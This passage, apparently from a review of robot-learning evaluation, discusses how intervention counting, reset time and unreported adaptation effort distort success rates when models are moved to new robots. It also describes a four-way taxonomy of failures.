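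Suppose two teams both report 80% success, but one recorded 20 demonstrations and calibrated its cameras once, while the other recorded 400 demonstrations and adjusted its controller for two weeks. A research laboratory may not mind the difference, but a small factory with one robot could probably manage only the first method.

How a team counts interventions can change the success rate. If a robot succeeds in 32 of 50 attempts and a person stops ten of the others to prevent a collision, the success rate is 64% when the stopped attempts count as failures. If the team leaves them out, the rate rises to 80% (32 of 40).

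Reset time affects how many tasks a robot completes per hour, even when both teams count every attempt. Two robots might each succeed 80% of the time and take one minute per attempt. If a person needs ten minutes to reset the first robot after each failure, an attempt takes three minutes on average, including resets, and the robot completes 16 tasks an hour. If the second robot recovers by itself in one minute, the average is 1.2 minutes and it completes 40 tasks an hour.

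Domae and colleagues suggest plotting a model's success against one measure of the effort spent adapting it to a new robot, such as demonstrations, robot trials or interventions. This plot, which they call an embodiment adaptation curve, would distinguish a model that works after five demonstrations from one that needs 100, and show when further effort stops helping. Few studies have published enough results to draw one. MOTIF, a method for learning from a small number of demonstrations, reported results for several amounts between one and 50, but Track2Act compared only a version with no training on the target robot and a version trained on all 400 recordings.

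A single curve plotted against the number of demonstrations can also understate the work a method needs, because the method may replace demonstrations with work that the curve leaves out. Such a curve would not count the minute of random motion that SPACE needs or the work of measuring every camera's position for OmniAct. Both may well take less work than recording demonstrations, but readers could tell only if the researchers also reported the hours spent.

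The card divides failures into four groups: misunderstanding the task or scene, mismatched data or commands, a motion that the new body can't reproduce, and problems during execution, such as a slipping gripper. Some failures belong to more than one group. If the model plans the right path for a cup but the gripper drops it, execution is the main cause, although the model may also have failed to account for how the new gripper makes contact. Recording the cause helps a developer choose what to fix. For example, an arm that stops short on every attempt probably needs its commands corrected before anyone records more demonstrations.
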